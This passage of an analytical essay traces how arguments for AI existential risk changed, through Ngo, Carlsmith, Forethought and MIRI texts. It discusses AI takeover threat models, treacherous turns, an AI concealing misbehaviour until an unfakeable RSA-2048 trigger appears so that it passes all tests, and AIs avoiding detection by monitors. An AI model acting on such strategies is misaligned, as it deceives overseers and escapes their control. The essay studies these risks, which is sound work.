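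Forethought's agenda paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), is broader than either of these works. It includes new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. Weapons and autocracy were already on Ngo's list. On digital beings, Dai had listed mind crime, and Shah had mentioned in his review that a detailed enough model of a person inside an AI might be conscious and able to suffer. The race for space was new, although Ngo had mentioned colonising the galaxy as an example of a huge project that a software bug could ruin.

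Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss how the challenges affect one another. Giving AIs more freedom could speed up gradual disempowerment or make a takeover easier, because the AIs would start with more power. But it could give them less reason to deceive people, since they could pursue their goals openly. In the inventories, the suffering of digital beings is a bad outcome to avoid, while in Moorhouse and MacAskill's account, the way people treat those beings also changes the chance of losing control to them.

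Ngo thought people might be able to postpone the human safety problem until civilisation was stable, and perhaps use AI to stop human values from drifting in the meantime. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. They argue that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI systems, because many important decisions would come in quick succession and be hard to reverse.

A commenter on their paper thought this breadth was mostly a distraction, arguing that takeover is the default outcome of building superintelligence and that the other challenges assume people will still be in control. If so, leaving space races or digital rights off a list matters very little.

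Moorhouse answered by comparing someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. All else being equal, work to prevent takeover is worth 60 times as much to the first person as to the second. Work on the other challenges is useful only if there is no takeover, so it is worth $40/99$, or about 0.4 times as much, to the first person. Even a large disagreement about takeover therefore makes only a moderate difference to the value of the other work. The commenter replied that 90% was a better estimate of the risk, which reduces the 0.4 to about 0.1. The commenter also thought that the only way to avoid a takeover was not to build superintelligence, in which case most of the other work would be unnecessary. So how complete an inventory needs to be depends on how likely its worst item is, and none of these inventories was designed to determine that.

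### The return of the intelligence explosion

In 2019 Ngo reported that researchers were talking less about recursive self-improvement as a reason AI would be dangerous, and Dai agreed that this change was real. But in 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill published a major paper with "intelligence explosion" in its title. They think one will more likely than not happen this century and may well begin within a decade.

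The inventories contain little about dates. In 2018, when asked about deep learning experts such as Andrew Ng who didn't seem worried about superintelligence, Garfinkel recalled that Ng had compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel didn't think AI being far off was a compelling reason to ignore it, since nobody could be very confident about the timing. But he didn't expect any truly irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was quite rapid. The possibility that an intelligence explosion might begin within a decade is a stronger objection to that expectation than to his doubts about a jump.

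Moorhouse and MacAskill think that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade. Their case doesn't depend on a single system that rewrites itself. They expect very rapid progress even if there is no software feedback loop, developers soon stop increasing computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now. A feedback loop would make progress faster still.

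A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a project that stays eight months ahead of its rival leads by the equivalent of almost 7 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the smaller gap in Kokotajlo's example of the two navies. If the century of progress takes three years instead, the same lead is equivalent to about 22 years. Leads like these could matter a great deal in a war, but they are much smaller than the lead Bostrom's single system has over the rest of the world.

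Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a strong lead would let a country and its allies slow down during the period of fastest change, and that they could promise to share the benefits with their rivals. They reason that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for people, who usually gain less from each extra slice, but an AI that values every slice equally would be indifferent between the two. Bostrom had this difference in mind when he doubted that a machine would share people's caution about large gambles.

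Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest starting the explosion earlier to spread it out. If developers improve algorithms now, less room for improvement will remain later, and the software feedback loop will run into limits on computing power sooner. The commenter who worried about takeover called this reckless, because nobody knows exactly when recursive self-improvement would begin. The commenter was still assuming, as in the classic argument, a threshold that developers could cross by accident. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead treat the explosion more as a process that peaks at a slower pace if it is spread over a longer time.

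Heads of AI companies were discussing the idea by September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion in a joint paper the same month. Cunningham and colleagues, also that month, found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to produce one.

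Amodei and Cunningham can both be right, because a loop can speed up research without causing an explosion. Suppose that each gain in research productivity leads to a further gain $f$ times as large, which leads to another, and so on. Ignoring compounding, an initial gain $g$ eventually becomes

$$g\,(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-f} \qquad \text{if } 0 \le f < 1$$

If $f$ is 0.5, an initial gain of 10% grows to 20% and stops. If $f$ is 0.9, the same gain grows to 100%. The total increases without limit only if $f$ is 1 or more. In Grace's example of a faster search engine, a 10% improvement saved 0.05% of the company's working time, so $f$ was about 0.005. For AI that writes code and runs experiments, $f$ could be much larger and still be below 1.

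An industry-wide loop doesn't guarantee that companies will stay close together. If one company has an $f$ of 0.9 and another has 0.95, the second gets twice as much from the same initial improvement, because $1/(1-f)$ is 20 instead of 10. Small differences in $f$ matter more as it approaches 1. But if researchers move between companies and discoveries spread quickly, each improvement helps everyone and the gap may stay small. Kokotajlo and his critics had the same dispute about leaks and leads in 2019, but now several companies are using AI to build its successors.

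So the premise that returned is mainly that progress could be extremely fast. It doesn't include the claim that one system will suddenly emerge in a world where AI hardly matters. Garfinkel doubted that claim, and AI's wide use by 2026 has made it harder to defend. Ngo was probably right about what people emphasised in 2019, but some of them had set the feedback loop aside without refuting it. Dai's first item describes the feedback loop's later role quite well, because people might have too little time to make AI safe whether the explosion happens inside one machine or across an industry.

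## What later reconstructions took from the stocktakes

Dai's list anticipated some of what researchers wrote in 2025, but they could have had the same ideas without reading it. To show that a stocktake influenced later work, we need evidence from the later documents. A writer restating the case for AI risk might cite a stocktake, organise the argument in the same way or answer one of its criticisms. A citation shows only that the writer knew about the stocktake. A shared structure may be a coincidence, because the argument can be presented in only a few sensible orders. A reply to a criticism is better evidence, because the writer would have had less reason to include it if nobody had made the criticism.

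DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), for example, links to Dai and Kokotajlo's list, so people at DeepMind knew about it. To show that the list shaped their views, we would need to find an idea they got from it. That would be hard, because Dai himself had said that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around since the field's early days.

### Ngo merges his own arguments

Ngo is the easiest to trace because he wrote both a stocktake and a reconstruction, a later attempt to restate the case with explicit premises. He eventually added a note to his 2019 list saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now saw the maximiser argument, target loading, the prosaic alignment problem and the claim that humans would become the second most intelligent species as facets of one argument, which he called the second species argument. He also no longer really thought of the human safety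 problem as an AI safety problem.

He developed the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (September 2020), a report of about 15,000 words. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments because the early work was less relevant to modern machine learning and the recent work was scattered and brief. He had planned only to summarise other people's views, but the report increasingly came to represent his own. In 2019 he had asked researchers to publish more of their basic reasoning, and with this report he did so himself.

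Ngo defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

The second premise needs the most explanation, since nobody would train an AI on a goal that covers the whole world. Ngo answers that goals can broaden. Someone who has learned to want to be the most important person in their tribe might later discover a million other tribes. They might go on caring only about their own tribe, or start wanting to be the most important person they know of. Ngo expects that an AI's goals will sometimes generalise in the second way when it leaves its training environment.

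In the report's conclusion, Ngo says he is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, in each case assuming that the earlier premises are true. The probability of the whole argument is the product

$$P(1)\times P(2 \mid 1)\times P(3 \mid 1,2)\times P(4 \mid 1,2,3)$$

With invented numbers that follow Ngo's order of confidence, the product might be $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8$, or about 30%. If someone persuades him that the second premise is only 30% likely, the total falls by half. In his 2019 list, he could have given up one argument and kept the other five. Merging them made the case clearer but left fewer arguments to fall back on.

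Ngo left misuse and harmful changes to the structure of society, such as a greater concentration of economic power, out of the argument. He didn't deny that these could be dangerous, but he gave little credence to arguments that structural changes would do long-term harm until people had explored them more thoroughly. He counted Christiano's "whimper" scenario among these structural changes, which is a little surprising because his main argument included the prosaic alignment problem, also taken from Christiano. The difference may be that the prosaic problem involves AIs with values of their own, while in the whimper scenario people lose control to systems that are very good at raising the scores people gave them.

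Ngo also cautioned people who argue that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. Most safety researchers thought the chance was much higher. If it really was that low, Ngo thought, the field's concepts and arguments probably contained basic confusions, which people should clear up before starting technical work. Two months earlier, Garfinkel had put the chance at 1% or less and still said it justified a lot of work. The two may not have disagreed much in practice, because Garfinkel also wanted people to examine the arguments, and Ngo was leaving full-time technical research to do that.

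### What the commenters objected to

Ngo circulated the report as a draft and later published much of the discussion in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Will MacAskill worried that Ngo was defending the claim, which few people dispute, that history will eventually be mostly about what AI systems do and that the result probably won't be what we want. MacAskill thought the real controversy was about the much stronger claim that the transition will happen in our lifetime, will be fast, and will end with one AI that has more power than all others combined, and that people can affect it in lasting ways.

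Ngo agreed that he was defending the weaker claim but thought many people would reject even that. For example, some think people will keep enough power over AIs that human choices remain the main influence on the future. Others might expect the future to differ from what we want only about as much as our society differs from what our great-great-grandparents wanted.

Ngo said he didn't want the argument to depend on a takeoff that lasts less than a month, but he thought a takeoff of less than a decade was fairly plausible. He didn't think his arguments would be very sensitive to whether it was closer to a month or a decade. He also thought Yudkowsky had given a strong argument that progress will eventually be much faster than it is now. Max Daniel, another commenter, objected that in many fields ideas are getting harder to find, so research needs ever more input. Ngo thought this effect was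 far too small to matter next to a difference in intelligence like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

MacAskill also raised Garfinkel's problem of leverage, which is that people may not be able to make a difference to the outcome. The problem is worse if many generations of AIs gradually take over the economy than if a single AI quickly comes to dominate. Ngo accepted that he should probably argue that people can make a difference, and sketched an argument that changing the goals of the first AGIs is feasible and would have a lasting influence.

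One reader doubted that a sudden transition would be easier to influence, because people would have to know when and where it would happen and finish all the alignment work in time. In a slower transition, developers might have to choose between two designs that are about equally useful in the short term, and a few researchers could persuade the field to choose the safer one. This answers Garfinkel better than Ngo's sketch does, because it doesn't depend on the first AGIs being especially important.

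Garfinkel also commented on the draft and doubted that there would be a distinct takeoff period. He had already told Lempel that AI would probably be far better than people at most things before it could do everything they can. In his comment, he added that we can treat human intelligence as a single quantity only because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that this may not be true of AI systems. A reader replied that a period can be very different from the present without having a clear starting point.

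Garfinkel made the same point about power-seeking as he had with his aeroplane windows example. He said that a very large share of possible cars have no working steering wheel, but people don't build them. Shlegeris began the discussion by defending the idea that an AI with a utility function will seek resources, and at the end he said he had changed his mind.

Matthew Graves answered with a comparison to aerodynamics, which limits which planes stay in the air, though people can still build others. In the same way, an AI that functions well may tend to have certain drives because they help it function. Ngo thought this depended on how developers train the AI. He thought the pressure towards agency would almost definitely exist if they made many agents compete in a simulated world, but could be very weak if they trained a system first on language and then on mathematics. This helps explain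 why he was least confident in his second premise.

Garfinkel was also unsure that companies and governments would rush to deploy unsafe systems. A self-driving Uber car had killed one person, and that death seemed to have slowed the whole technology down, even though ordinary car crashes kill about 30,000 people a year in the same country. The US air force had been slow to adopt drones despite their obvious usefulness. These examples show that people can be slow to adopt a useful technology, but they are less relevant to one that seems to be working well. By 2026, many companies had adopted AI agents quickly.

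Kokotajlo thought Ngo's argument didn't need AIs to have insatiable goals. Europeans conquered the Americas without having such goals. They had the power to take what they wanted and cared little about the people who lived there, so even a small gain, such as cheaper cotton, was reason enough. Ngo agreed and planned to rewrite the draft to allow for this. If Kokotajlo was right, the second premise could be weaker, because indifferent AIs with modest goals might also be a threat.

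Ngo thought developers couldn't train an AI out of making a treacherous turn, because they can't simulate everything relevant to its decision about when to turn on people. Graves replied that they could simulate most of the obvious opportunities, for example by giving a simulated robot a fake reward button and teaching it not to press it. But an AI might wait for a signal that its developers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. An AI that misbehaved only after seeing those factors would pass every test. This might answer Garfinkel's expectation that clumsy deceptions would come first, although only an unusual AI would settle on such a signal.

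### Carlsmith without a takeoff

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) reconstructs the argument more formally. He considered Ngo's report the existing overall analysis most similar to his own. He argues that (1) by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works; (2) they will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways; (5) this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. He first put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

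Carlsmith distinguishes fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoffs from each other, and from an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement. His argument assumes none of these, and he disagreed with people who assumed the risk required some combination of them. Many AIs could compete and cooperate with each other in complicated ways while leaving humans out, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world even though no single person or institution rules it.

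In a footnote, Carlsmith notes that Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had "shifted" or "drifted", and adds that Ngo had since changed his views. Carlsmith saw some of this shift in places, but says that for him and various people he knew, the basic thrust had been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might by default have reason to disempower humans. He says people sometimes treat a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff as essential to this argument, but he doesn't.

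This need not contradict Adamczewski, who found three steps in the argument that depend on a jump. Adamczewski asked what Bostrom needed to conclude that a catastrophe is *likely*, while Carlsmith asked whether there is a substantial risk of one, and a jump can be necessary for the first conclusion but not the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of Carlsmith's six premises is 60% likely given the ones before it. The chance that all six are true is $0.6^6$, or about 4.7%. If a jump made it harder for people to regain control, and so raised the probability of the fifth premise to 90%, the chance would be $0.6^5 \times 0.9$, or about 7%. In this example, a jump increases the risk by half, but most of the risk exists without it.

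The "basic thrust" is also so general that almost any change to the argument would leave it intact. Carlsmith's words would still describe the argument if thousands of AIs replaced one, if takeoff lasted decades instead of days, and if the goal were badly learned instead of badly written. So he can be right that the thrust stayed the same, and Adamczewski can be right that the premises supporting it changed. Carlsmith's account is good evidence of his own reasons, but he doesn't say how many other people he had in mind, and most of the researchers in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey reported lowering their estimates for the superintelligence scenario.

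Carlsmith's report is good evidence that earlier arguments had relied partly on the jump, because without it he had to explain why people would fail to act on warnings. He quotes Garfinkel's argument from the 2020 interview that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith agrees that AIs will probably misbehave visibly while they are still weak, and that this should worry people a great deal. But he thinks relying on these "warning shots" is too optimistic, for several reasons.

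Carlsmith argues, as Shah had, that people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. He adds that warning shots may become rarer as AIs become more capable, even if they are no safer, because a more capable AI is better at predicting what it will get caught doing. In a footnote, he suggests that there might be almost no period of clumsy misbehaviour, because the understanding that lets an AI see that power is useful is closely related to the understanding that lets it avoid getting caught. This could be true even if AI improved gradually overall.

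People might also see the danger and go ahead anyway. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges that an AI disaster could be more sudden and easier to trace to whoever caused it. Both differences would give people stronger reasons to act than they have had with the climate.

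Carlsmith partly accepts Garfinkel's point about usefulness. He doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that can't follow instructions sensibly, just as nobody could sell the robot in Garfinkel's example that tears up cushions. He worries about systems that are both useful and misaligned. Imagine that scientists breed chimpanzees who are much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. If a pandemic starts and the chimpanzees can quickly design a vaccine, there will be strong pressure to let them, even if everyone suspects that they would seize power given the chance.

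Garfinkel also influenced smaller details of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith thanks him for stressing that the people who deploy a dangerous AI might suffer from it personally, unlike most polluters, and for pointing out that a company can decide to recall a product quickly. Both points weaken the case for catastrophe. Garfinkel had complained in 2018 that the classic argument had received too little serious criticism, and his own criticism helped to improve it.

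But Carlsmith deliberately didn't discuss which interventions could reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other problems, so his report doesn't answer Garfinkel's question about leverage. Ngo's published comments contain only a sketch of an answer.

Carlsmith was also more cautious than Ngo about the comparison between species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. And like the gorillas in Shah's argument, chimpanzees didn't design the species that overtook them. In the first essay of a later series, Carlsmith called the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, but repeated that it was very far from airtight.

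### MIRI restates the classic argument

Rob Bensinger and colleagues published *The Problem* in 2025 at MIRI, where Yudkowsky had developed the classic argument, and Yudkowsky reviewed the text. Its first four main claims match Ngo's premises almost exactly, in the same order: AI won't stop at human level, superintelligent AI will pursue goals, these will be the wrong goals, and the AI will then be able to destroy us. This doesn't show that Bensinger borrowed from Ngo, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already used the same ideas.

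| | Ngo | Carlsmith | *The Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | Perhaps a decade or less | No assumption | Quickly, once AI reaches human level |
| Who takes control | One AI or many | One AI or many | Usually described as one superintelligence |
| Estimated risk | No overall figure | About 5%, later above 10% | Above 90% without an aggressive policy response |
| Connection to the stocktakes | Revises his own list | Names three of their authors and answers Garfinkel | Names none of them |

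Bensinger and colleagues' argument relies on AI advancing quickly. They expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, describe AIs that improve AI research in a self-reinforcing loop, and expect a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans very quickly. Unlike Bostrom's argument, theirs doesn't also require the system to be far ahead of every other AI.

Readers argued about whether the text needs a fast takeoff. One objected to the claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A defender admitted that this was hyperbole. By the defender's count, chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human ability to being far better than anyone, and Go programs took about 8 years to go from playing at all to the same point.

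This matters because a few years with AIs of roughly human ability would give people time to study them, use them for alignment research and perhaps use them to guard against more powerful ones. One critic thought a three-year window of this kind would make a takeover about three times less likely, and complained that the text left it out. A contributor to the text replied that most of its points fitted a fast takeoff more naturally but also held for a slow one. The contributor was 70% confident of this, and thought explaining the distinction would waste time in a short introduction.

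Another defender made the best argument that the text doesn't need a jump, asking readers to imagine raising a dragon in a city. However much experience you have with a baby dragon, it eventually becomes strong enough to burn the city down, and you have to hope that what you learned from the baby still applies. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or there are a hundred dragons with different owners, there will still be a first time when a mistake is fatal.

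A critic accepted that this risk can't be eliminated but saw no reason to expect people to fail. AIs might start wanting to take over long before they are able to, in which case researchers could study the problem and test solutions. Or AIs might be far more capable than people for a long time before they want to take over, in which case they could help with the research. The defender's argument is strongest if AIs start to want power at about the same time as they become able to take it, and the comparison with dragons gives no reason to expect that.

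The defender then made the prediction more specific by supposing that two dozen things change when AIs become capable of killing everyone. In this scenario, people notice early signs of 12 changes and find another 6 by looking hard, but miss the remaining 6. If a third of their solutions fail because of the changes they missed, the defender said, everyone dies. Another commenter thought it should be plenty if two thirds of the solutions worked.

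They made different assumptions about how the solutions combine. If there are six independent solutions, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and all of them have to work, the chance of survival is $(2/3)^6$, or about 9%. If any one of them is enough, for instance because each is a separate monitor that can trigger a shutdown, the chance is $1-(1/3)^6$, or about 99.9%. Real safety measures probably fall in between, and they wouldn't be independent if one capable AI were trying to defeat them all.

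So *The Problem* doesn't need a discontinuity to show that AI could be extremely dangerous, but it does need something more to justify a figure above 90%. A fast takeoff would help, though Bensinger and colleagues also give reasons why people might fail even with more time. In their view, AI companies aren't taking the problem seriously, too few experts can tell a good solution from a bad one, and AI will become so important to the economy that it would be hard to switch off. These reasons fill part of the gap that Adamczewski's analysis exposed in *Superintelligence*, whether or not anyone at MIRI had his essay in mind.

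### Would the same arguments have appeared anyway?

Ngo and Carlsmith might have written much the same reconstructions if nobody had published a stocktake, because deep learning had given them good reason to update the argument. Ngo said the early work fitted modern machine learning less well, and Carlsmith wanted to respond to objections raised since machine learning became prominent.

Christiano is the other obvious influence. He had published his doubts about a sudden takeoff before Garfinkel gave his talk. Ngo used Christiano's definition of takeoff, which is based on how quickly the economy doubles, and Christiano commented on Ngo's draft. Carlsmith cited one of Christiano's scenarios to show how a catastrophe could result from the combined actions of many uncoordinated AIs, and credited him with the RSA-2048 example.

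MIRI's text helps to separate these two explanations. Bensinger and colleagues had seen the same progress in deep learning, and they now consider inner misalignment more fundamental than the problem of choosing the right goal. But they still expect AI to improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive advantage. Progress in deep learning can therefore explain why people paid more attention to how training shapes an AI's goals. It doesn't seem enough to explain why Ngo and Carlsmith were willing to argue for AI risk without relying on a jump in capabilities, which Christiano's arguments explain better.

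Separating Christiano's influence from that of the stocktakes is much harder. Garfinkel and Adamczewski had both drawn on his work, so anyone who learned from them was partly learning from him. Ngo's list also included Christiano's prosaic alignment problem. Even if Carlsmith had cited only Christiano or only Adamczewski, he might have got the idea from Christiano and first seen its importance in Adamczewski's essay. Drafts from before and after he read each of them would be better evidence than footnotes.

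The citations are more informative about particular passages. Ngo's note shows that he started from his own list and decided that four of its entries belonged together. Carlsmith quotes Garfinkel in his section on warning shots, which shows that he was answering him. But Shah had told AI Impacts in 2019 that he expected small failures to come first and people to learn from them, so Carlsmith would probably have needed to answer that objection even if Garfinkel had not raised it.
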